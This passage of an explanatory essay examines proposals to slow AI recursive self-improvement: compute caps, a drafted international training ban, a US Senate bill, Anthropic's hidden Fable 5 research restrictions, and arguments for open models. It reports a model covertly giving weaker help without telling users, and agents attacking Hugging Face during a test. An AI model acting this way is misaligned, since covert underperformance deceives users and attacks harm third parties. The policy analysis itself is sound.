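This would slow the loop because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier company's compute could support the equivalent of a million top researchers. If a cap left a tenth of that compute for research, the company could still run about 100,000 of them, far more than the thousands of people it employs. But chips running these researchers can't also run experiments, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Human researchers don't need chips to think, so the cap would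 become more restrictive as AI took over their work.

The main alternative is for a regulator to approve each model after examining the developer's "safety case", which is the argument and evidence that the model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that a well-run risk-based system would be ideal. Companies would have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient, because it would lower their assessed risk. They could also advance faster when the evidence for safety was strong, which would leave more time to use capable models for safety research.

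The objection is that risk assessment is subjective, so the system works badly if the government is incompetent or malicious. Officials could accept weak evidence from a company they liked and reject good evidence from its rival. They would find it harder to argue that a company had used fewer chips than the records showed.

Like waiting periods, caps require someone to judge which work counts as capabilities research. If safety research falls under the cap, the cap slows the work that the delay is meant to make time for. If it is exempt, companies will be tempted to label their capabilities research as safety research.

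A fixed cap would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years a lab could train a model under the cap that would take nine times as much compute to train today. The cap itself should slow these gains, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. But a government that wanted to stop progress altogether would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms.

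### The Plan S agreement

Lifland's other candidate for an international deal is "Plan S". Scher and colleagues drafted this agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The US and China would lead it and try to bring in nearly every other country. Either of those two could veto decisions by the technical body that runs it.

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations involved, known as FLOP:

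| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with prior approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

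The technical body could change these numbers and make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. People could also keep using existing models.

Companies had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make future models more capable with the same compute.

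The limits on chips and training are meant to work together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most that anyone could run without monitoring, would take about a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP, where training requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned. A small group could therefore break the approval rule in secret fairly easily, but it would struggle to train a banned model on one such cluster.

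Better algorithms would gradually undo this. If the compute needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in five years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Eventually a home computer might be enough. A single discovery can also greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

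For this reason the agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. They acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the training limits meaningful.

The agreement has no fixed end date and could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a track record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

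Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean the world forgoes useful AI, the US gives up its lead, and governments gain powers to track chips and researchers that they could abuse. But they think the present course is more likely than a halt to end in authoritarian rule, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

The draft has a more specific weakness that has probably grown since 2025. It aims to stop development before AI can do much of the research itself. Once a model can do that, people can use it to look for better algorithms without training anything new, so limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run the model, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although people still choose most research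 directions. An agreement that left today's models in use would therefore have to rely heavily on its ban on research.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most far-reaching proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It has not become law.

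*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The US would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

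The bill is broader than its name suggests, partly because its definition of "superintelligence" includes systems that only equal people. Most researchers use the word for something far beyond human ability.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would make the leading models illegal now. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

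That result might appeal to someone who wants to stop frontier AI development, but it fits badly with the rest of the bill. A temporary pause and a review process would have little point for models that the precursor rule had already outlawed. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which would make an unclear definition more dangerous for the people who have to follow it.

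Some people who are open to a pause still oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and has wanted an agency for AI since at least 2023. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argues that a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" directed only at RSI. He said on a podcast that it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Reason found that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the definition, the hardest part of the narrower law, still has to be written.

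Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, was planning his own bill in September, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would temporarily ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, while the federal government puts safeguards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

### How a law could define RSI

Any such ban has to distinguish RSI from ordinary software work, and neither end of Amodei's spectrum provides a workable definition. A ban based on the broad end would also cover normal practice, and a lab could avoid a ban on full RSI by having an employee approve each step.

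The Sanders and Casar bill defines the problem by what a model can do. This is difficult because the ability to do AI research is mostly a combination of general abilities. A model that can write complex programs, run tests and interpret the results can work on a hospital's records system or on a better AI model. To remove its ability to do AI research, developers might have to remove much of its ability to do other software work.

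"Greatly accelerate" also needs a number and a baseline. For example, a model might double the speed of one kind of research task while barely speeding up the project as a whole, because people still have to wait for large training runs. A court would need to know which speed the law refers to and what year to compare it with.

A law could instead regulate what people do with a model, as Amodei's waiting period does. This spares the hospital, but regulators have to know what happens inside the lab. Plan S and compute caps mostly avoid defining RSI by limiting things that inspectors can count. However, they also restrict harmless work that needs many chips, and they miss a breakthrough that needs few. A criminal law may still work better with a crude limit that people can understand in advance than with a precise definition that nobody can apply.

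### Amodei's reply

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei addressed feasibility in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, little more than the right data and enough computation, so if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable to an economy and an army, and an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

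Pause advocates accept much of this. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by the US alone would gain little, and that neither government was worried enough to sign their agreement when they wrote it. But they dispute the conclusion about enforcement because, even if the recipe is simple, frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments can look for. Amodei's September plan includes seeking agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that compliance can be verified, so he can't reject a halt just because it requires China's cooperation. He can reasonably say that China is less likely to agree to stop than to slow down, and would have more to gain by cheating on a halt.

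His argument about benefits is harder to answer. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as he believes, a ten-year halt might lead to a great many preventable deaths. The exceptions in Plan S would preserve some of the medical benefits, but not discoveries that require more capable general models.

Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how long it lasts and how much risk it removes, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, or 13 years of deaths at the current rate. So even if advanced AI could prevent every death, a delay of up to 13 years would save more lives than it lost, provided it removed the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, a delay of much more than a year would lose more lives than it saved. Scher and colleagues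 cite an estimate by Amodei of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. Someone could share his view of the danger and still reject a long pause if they doubted that the extra years would make AI much safer.

The disagreement about safety is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland does not think researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Both are judgements about research that nobody has done yet. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind, but that offers limited reassurance. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the evidence that would change his mind might come from a model that is already dangerous.

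If China did refuse to stop, Lifland and Amodei would disagree less. Lifland's fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also slowing China down. Amodei already wants to slow American companies and keep export controls on China, so they would mostly be arguing about how much of the American lead to give up for safety.

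## The Claude Fable 5 restrictions and Jeremy Howard's proposal

The laws and treaties proposed so far would bind every leading lab. In June 2026 Anthropic took a narrower step, limiting how much its best public model would help customers with frontier AI development while leaving its own staff free to use the model for that work. In the protest that followed, the researcher Jeremy Howard made a very short proposal for slowing recursive self-improvement, although he doesn't want to slow it at all.

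### The hidden restrictions

On 4 June Anthropic published its account of how Claude helps to build Claude. The company wrote that the world should have the option to slow down or pause AI development, and that it expected to do so itself if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one lab alone would change who was in front but accomplish much less. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which is a stronger position than the one in the account.

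Five days later the company released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small group of approved users. If someone asked Fable 5 for help with certain cybersecurity or biology topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

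Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but less well and without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety and abilities. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic could alter the request before it reached the model, steer the model's internal activity, or use a version with a little extra training. The targeted topics included pretraining software, systems for spreading training over many chips, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

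The effect on AI development could be large despite these small numbers, because very few organisations train frontier models. A measure could reach all of them and still affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Customers also could not check the estimate. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objected that Anthropic had written the definition of frontier development without publishing it, trained the classifier that applied it, and designed the measures to leave no trace that an outsider could count.

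Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the restrictions to concern about speeding up AI development overall, though the company was unsure how severe that risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but developers could ignore those terms more easily than a restriction built into the product.

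The same document says that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sees a tension in Anthropic judging the model too weak to count as a danger under its own rules on automated research but strong enough to keep away from rivals' research. Both judgements can be right, since a model could help a rival a good deal without doubling anyone's pace of progress. But Anthropic applied a much lower threshold to other people's use of the model than to its own.

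### The protest and the apology

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would get worse help. Most medical projects don't involve the kind of work Anthropic had listed, so the limits probably wouldn't have affected them. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer couldn't be sure the limits weren't the cause.

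In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his site Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. He thought the company was entitled to restrict its product, but that the inconsistency made this "safety" measure look like a way to protect its lead. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

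Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, "and we apologize for not getting the balance right." From then on, requests the classifier flagged would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would be able to see the switch.

The company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. If users can see when the model switches, they can keep rewording a request until it doesn't. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover a wider range of requests than a hidden one, including more harmless ones. For this reason, the company warned alongside its apology that users might see more false positives.

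Mowshowitz defends the restriction but not the secrecy. He thinks Anthropic has legitimate commercial and safety reasons to keep its best model from helping competitors build theirs. But even if the hidden measures affected only 0.03 percent of requests, many more people would wonder whether an odd answer was sabotage. He would prefer a visible downgrade ten times as often. Secrecy also made real failures harder to recognise. The system card assessed the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, but a developer who received subtly bad code could not have told whether the model was misbehaving or Anthropic's policy was working as planned.

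### What applies now

The restriction is still in force in its visible form. It covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes "a narrow set" of frontier development tasks that now go to Opus 5. Its examples are distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels (the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips.

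Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that they pay for these refusals even if the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It also says that harmless machine-learning work can set off the classifier. It describes the restricted category as help with developing "competing AI models" and does not mention the pace of AI. That wording lends some support to Lambert's suspicion, although one would not expect a technical manual to state the company's motives in full.

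### Howard's two rules

On 10 June Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, posted what he called an "easy solution" for slowing recursive self-improvement. As quoted by Willison (2026), it has two rules:

1. The lab with the top-ranked model must agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI.
2. All other labs and users must be allowed to use that model.

Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," and that the arrangement would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of choosing the opposite of the safe path by using its top model for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

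On recursive self-improvement, Howard wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", not slow it down. His proposal is for people who do want to slow it down. He argues that if they have the best model, they should make sure their own organisation can't use it.

### Whether the frontier would stop

Howard's claim is true as long as everyone else is behind. If the leader stops advancing, a weaker lab can't move the frontier until it catches up. But the second rule lets weaker labs use the best model in the world to catch up.

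Suppose lab A's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and lab B's scores 90. Suppose also that a lab gains one point a month when it can use the best available model for its research, and that the lab under the ban gains nothing.

| Month | Lab A | Lab B | Lab under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | A |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | A |
| 11 | 100 | 101 | B |
| 13 | 102 | 101 | A |
| 15 | 102 | 103 | B |

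For ten months the frontier stays at 100 while B catches up with the help of A's model. In month 11 B reaches 101, so the ban passes to B and A resumes its research. A then overtakes B, and the ban passes back. The labs take turns advancing the frontier, which rises by one point every two months, and after the first ten months they are never more than a point apart. Without the ban, A would have reached 115 by month 15 if it had gained a point every month.

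So under these assumptions the rule produces a pause about as long as the leader's original lead, followed by progress at half speed. More competitors would weaken the effect. If n equally fast labs are close together and one of them is always paused, the frontier moves at roughly (n − 1)/n of its normal speed, or 80 percent with five labs. The pause might also be short, since Amodei believes the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

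Real labs would not gain a steady point a month. B could probably reach 100 faster than in the example, because it could train on the outputs of A's model and copy methods that A had already shown to work. Going beyond 100 might take it much longer. If no other lab could get past 100 even with A's model, the frontier would stop, but it would stop because the research was too difficult, and a definition cannot settle how difficult the research is.

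The example gives more support to Howard's claim about power. A leading lab that has to stop and share its best model can't get far ahead of the others, even though the frontier still moves. The proposal therefore looks better as a way to keep labs level than as a way to slow them down.

### Rankings, older models and hidden models

Someone would have to decide which model is best, and the leading models may excel at different things. Testing them can also be difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or to include its refusals and the answers from Opus 4.8. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

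A good reply is that the rule doesn't need an exact ranking. It could cover every lab whose best model scores within some margin of the top, with evaluators inside the labs testing unreleased models. That would also prevent the leaders from taking turns. In the example, a margin of ten points would stop both A and B, and the frontier wouldn't advance until a third lab caught up. But a wider margin would stop more labs, making the rule more like the general slowdown that Howard opposes.

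The leader could also continue its research with people and older models, though the ban would still slow it down. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in the last year by as much as would previously have taken two years, and that AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic is working at twice its old speed and would work at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Losing all AI help would therefore slow it by about 40 percent. Howard's rule would take away only its top model, so the slowdown would be smaller, and A in the example would keep making progress during its ban.

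A stricter rule could forbid the leader from using any model better than the best one its rivals have built, so A would have to work with tools at B's level. A would still advance, but it would get no research benefit from its lead.

Incentives are a harder problem. Under Howard's rule, a lab just behind the leader can use the best model for research and the leader can't, so every lab has a reason to prefer second place. Someone who wants a slowdown may welcome this, because the frontier stops advancing if every lab waits for another to go first. But a lab could also pretend to be second by finishing a stronger model, keeping it out of the rankings, and using it privately to build the next one.

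Labs already use models internally before release. Interconnects estimates that the public waited more than two months for Fable 5 after training ended, although Lambert calls the basis for that figure imperfect. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. In *4 posts tagged "recursive-self-improvement"*, Willison guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a ranking of public models would have left out the model that mattered most for research.

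To prevent this, the ban would have to start when training ends, and someone inside the lab would have to confirm the date. The rule about access is harder to enforce so early, because giving everyone else the model at once would leave the lab no time to test it for other dangers. Outsiders would have to wait during testing, although the lab couldn't use the model on frontier work in the meantime either. A short delay for testing seems reasonable, and the lab could also keep its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons while lifting those on AI research.

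A lab cannot always guarantee access for everyone else, even if it wants to. The US order against foreign users led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after Howard's post, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

### Consistency and access

Howard's post combines a charge of inconsistency with a case for wide access, and either could be right without the other.

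The charge is that a company that wants AI to slow down should start by limiting its own use of the best model. Anthropic can partly answer this. In its June account, it favoured a slowdown that other labs would join and could verify, and a company can support that without promising to stop alone. It could also argue that rivals' use of Claude is more dangerous than its own because Anthropic has better safeguards. That might be true, but Anthropic would be judging its own case and would gain commercially from that conclusion.

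Its answer is weakest on the overall pace of AI, which the system card gave as a reason for the restriction. A customer who starts well behind has to catch up before moving the frontier, while Anthropic's own researchers can move it directly. Their advantage can be large. In a November video for investors, transcribed by Willison, Anthropic said that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, and that such work used to take dozens of engineers months. If pace is the worry, in-house use is the obvious thing to restrict first, and Anthropic took a small step toward that later in November with its 14-day waiting period.

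None of this shows that everyone else should have the model. If wide access were dangerous, a leader that called for slowing down while using its own model at full speed would still be inconsistent. But it could fix that without giving outsiders more access, by barring everyone, including its own staff, from using the model for frontier research.

Howard's worry about the balance of power would apply in full even if the leading lab had never called for a slowdown and openly kept its best model to itself to win the race. Nobody could accuse that lab of inconsistency. Neyshabur's main objection is that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall, which could also be true whatever Anthropic had said about pausing.

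## The case for open models and many developers

Jeremy Howard's wish to open up recursive self-improvement goes back to an argument he made in July 2023. A white paper, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google, had just proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps licences for developing them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) replied that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wanted certainty would have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, while staff at the company running the service would still have the full model.

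Howard expected this advantage to grow. Google had already used AI to design neural networks and to improve the methods for training them. People with a full model can retrain it, study its internal activity and edit its weights, so they can build the next model faster than people who can only chat with it. As a result, the big companies get bigger and the others can't compete. Howard was worried about who would control this loop, while Amodei worries about its speed.

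He also expected restrictions to fail. Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them, so people without access would steal them, bribe someone for them, or spend about $100 million training their own model. He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI, hold people liable for harm they do with it, and make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

Two parts of this argument now look weaker. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, which means far fewer outsiders can train their own. That makes concentration a bigger worry than in 2023, but it also makes restrictions look less futile. Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does no harm until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and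 a rule that covered only products would not have applied.

### What a lead is worth

Faster progress makes a lead of any given length more valuable, because the leader can do more that the follower can't. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader scores about 1.4 times as high as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader scores 4 times as high, and if it doubles every month, 64 times.

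It would probably lose time as well, since the leader does its research with a better model and often with more chips. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball forecast in February 2026 that automation would expand each frontier lab's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, more than any university could hire. If the labs keep these automated researchers to themselves, the lab with the best system today may also make every later advance first.

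People who accept this argument care about when access widens. Outsiders can understand the leading methods and contribute to them while the gap is small, but once it is large, they have little to offer in return for access and the leader has more to lose by sharing. The argument is weaker if each round of improvement yields less than the last, because followers could then catch up without much help.

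Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta and started a company called AMI Labs, favours open models but is sceptical of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a UN speech in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that AI systems hardly improve themselves outside programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that human-level AI is much more than two or three years away. His exception is a large one, since much AI research consists of writing programs and measuring how well they work, but his case for open models doesn't depend on RSI.

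### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft led it and interprets it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds. The signatories argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, give customers control over their own data, and keep advanced AI from depending on "a small number of single points of failure". They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions, but they do not promise to publish any models themselves.

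Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Free models help these companies much as cheap petrol helps a carmaker. Constantin (2026) noted on the day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell access to closed models, had not signed.

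By August the list of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had grown more than tenfold and included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, though not Anthropic. Two of the leading sellers of closed models signed, which suggests that signing commits a company to little. A company can defend everyone's right to publish weights while keeping its best ones secret. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that the letter's arguments are right, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to sign.

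### Who may do research

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote his essay soon after the dispute over Claude Fable 5. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He was alarmed less by the particular restriction than by Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few labs or getting its consent. He thinks many of the people who run these labs are thoughtful, but that their good intentions are no substitute for a system of governance.

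Konwinski compares AI with the early internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to keep networks closed, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start businesses without the network owner's permission. The example is good evidence that this kind of freedom leads people to invent more, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a new website could not help design a more capable successor to itself.

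This argument is also stronger against private gatekeepers than public ones. An elected government could decide who may do frontier research, as Amodei's programme would partly allow. Howard had already objected that a licensing board would be undemocratic, that the established companies would probably capture it, and that it might become the most powerful group in the world. These are serious objections to a general licence for building advanced models, but they have less force against a waiting period that applies only to frontier labs and doesn't let officials choose who may enter the field.

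### Finding faults and defending against attacks

Konwinski describes safety as "error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge accepted practice and find mistakes, and he wants many more researchers to do the same for AI. David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, warns in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that a model's explanation of its answer may only be a plausible story produced after the fact. If a closed model gives a different answer next year, the user can't tell whether the world has changed or the company has changed the model. Someone who kept a copy of an open model can at least run the old version again.

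Siegel and the signatories of the open-weights letter both point to open-source software, where developers all over the world can find and fix bugs. Nobody can spot a mistake in a model's weights by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. But outsiders who have the weights can probe the model's internal activity and retrain it to see what changes, which is much more than a customer can usually do. Repairs are still harder than in ordinary software. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

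The best example of an open model helping a defender comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. The records contained working attack code, and commercial American models refused to process them because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the passwords and other credentials in the records within the company.

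Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded, "We defended ourselves with an open model." This is only one case, and he has a business interest in the conclusion. A lab could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders a version of its model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company would have to get approval before it was attacked and then send its secrets to the lab.

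### Shared methods

In the 1980s, Siegel thought software would advance only if companies kept control of their code. His office at MIT was next door to that of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Stallman thought that code was a form of knowledge and that nobody should lock it away, and after about two years of arguments he won Siegel over. Open-source software now runs most of the internet, and Siegel says a generation of engineers learned from it how to build systems. He fears that if most science comes to rely on AI, companies that restrict access to AI will also restrict access to much of science.

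Delangue thinks sharing also makes a country's labs progress faster. Quartz (2026) reports his view that Chinese developers gain from a culture of openness while American ones are "building in silos". Over the past year, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, more than any other country's. He said he wouldn't be surprised if China started to dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027.

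The download figures are weak evidence for this. They leave out the closed models that American labs sell through their own services. In August, The Next Web judged that US companies still led many frontier benchmarks. Chinese labs may be catching up because they share methods, but talent, spending and what they learn from American models could also explain it.

The last of these is disputed. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks lawmakers to address unlawful copying through narrower rules. Anthropic responded three days later by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though Willison notes that it also denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models. The outcome matters for RSI because distillation is one way for developers who are behind to catch up.

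### Dependence on a few suppliers

LeCun worries most about how AI will affect what people read and believe. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he says no assistant can be unbiased. If a handful of companies in the United States and China supply all the assistants, he thinks democracy, human rights and smaller languages will suffer. He wants many kinds of assistant for the same reason that people need a diverse press.

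Dependence also has more immediate risks. In June, a US government order led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers could do nothing about it. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but those people still depend on its developer for the next one. If RSI makes models go out of date faster, downloaded models will lose their value sooner. Siegel calls openness that a company can switch off "a favor" and points out that the companies that publish weights today have not promised to do so for their most capable future systems.

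In the speech Belshaw transcribed, LeCun says people greatly overstate the dangers of open AI, and he compares limits on access with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. But unlike a press, which only prints what people give it, an AI agent can carry out an attack. Siegel concedes a similar point, that releasing a model gives people a capability that a research paper would only describe. He thinks the right test is whether an open model adds meaningful risk beyond what people can already get elsewhere. This test is more useful than LeCun's analogy because it can give different answers for different models.

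### What there is to open

People who talk about opening up AI may mean any of several things, and each is of limited use without the others.

| What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and retrain a finished model | An account of how the developer made it |
| Training code | Repeat the method or change it | Data and many chips |
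| Training data | Check what the model learned from | Code and many chips |
| Compute | Run experiments and train models | Good ideas and people to test them |
| Research agents | Automate much of the work of testing ideas | Compute for the agents and their experiments |

Most models called open come with the weights and little else. Siegel says the code and data behind these models matter most for understanding AI, and that developers are becoming secretive about them faster than about anything else. He wants governments to give compute grants to researchers who work openly, and to require that AI built with public money be open by default.

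Konwinski proposes a "research commons", backed by public and charitable money, that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, the latest models and operational support. He doesn't expect it to match the budgets of the largest labs, but he hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. According to Turing Post, Delangue expects the number of people who train, adapt and run models themselves to grow from a few million to tens of millions, and perhaps 100 million.

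He would still regulate AI, mainly through laws on applications, with some duties on online services and none on weights. He compares weights to steel, services to engines, and finished applications to cars. Governments crash-test cars, but nobody asks a steel mill to guarantee that its steel will never end up in something dangerous. The comparison works well for applications such as hiring tools, which have to obey employment law whatever model they use, but less well for RSI, which can go on inside a lab before there is any application to regulate.

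### AutoResearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, showed that an improvement loop can run on a single graphics card. In his AutoResearch project, an AI agent improves the training of a small language model. According to his announcement, quoted by Garry's List, a person writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and the agent edits the training program, which is only about 630 lines long.

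The agent changes something, such as the network's design or learning rate, trains the model for five minutes, and measures the loss on text held back from training. If the loss is lower, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Because every run takes the same time, the agent can compare small and large networks fairly. But a change that helps in the first five minutes may not help in a run that lasts for weeks.

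Karpathy let the agent work for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 percent faster. This test was more important because it showed that the gains could carry over to at least one other model. If a developer could speed up training by another 11 percent in every round, seven rounds would double its speed, but the experiment doesn't show that later rounds would produce gains as large.

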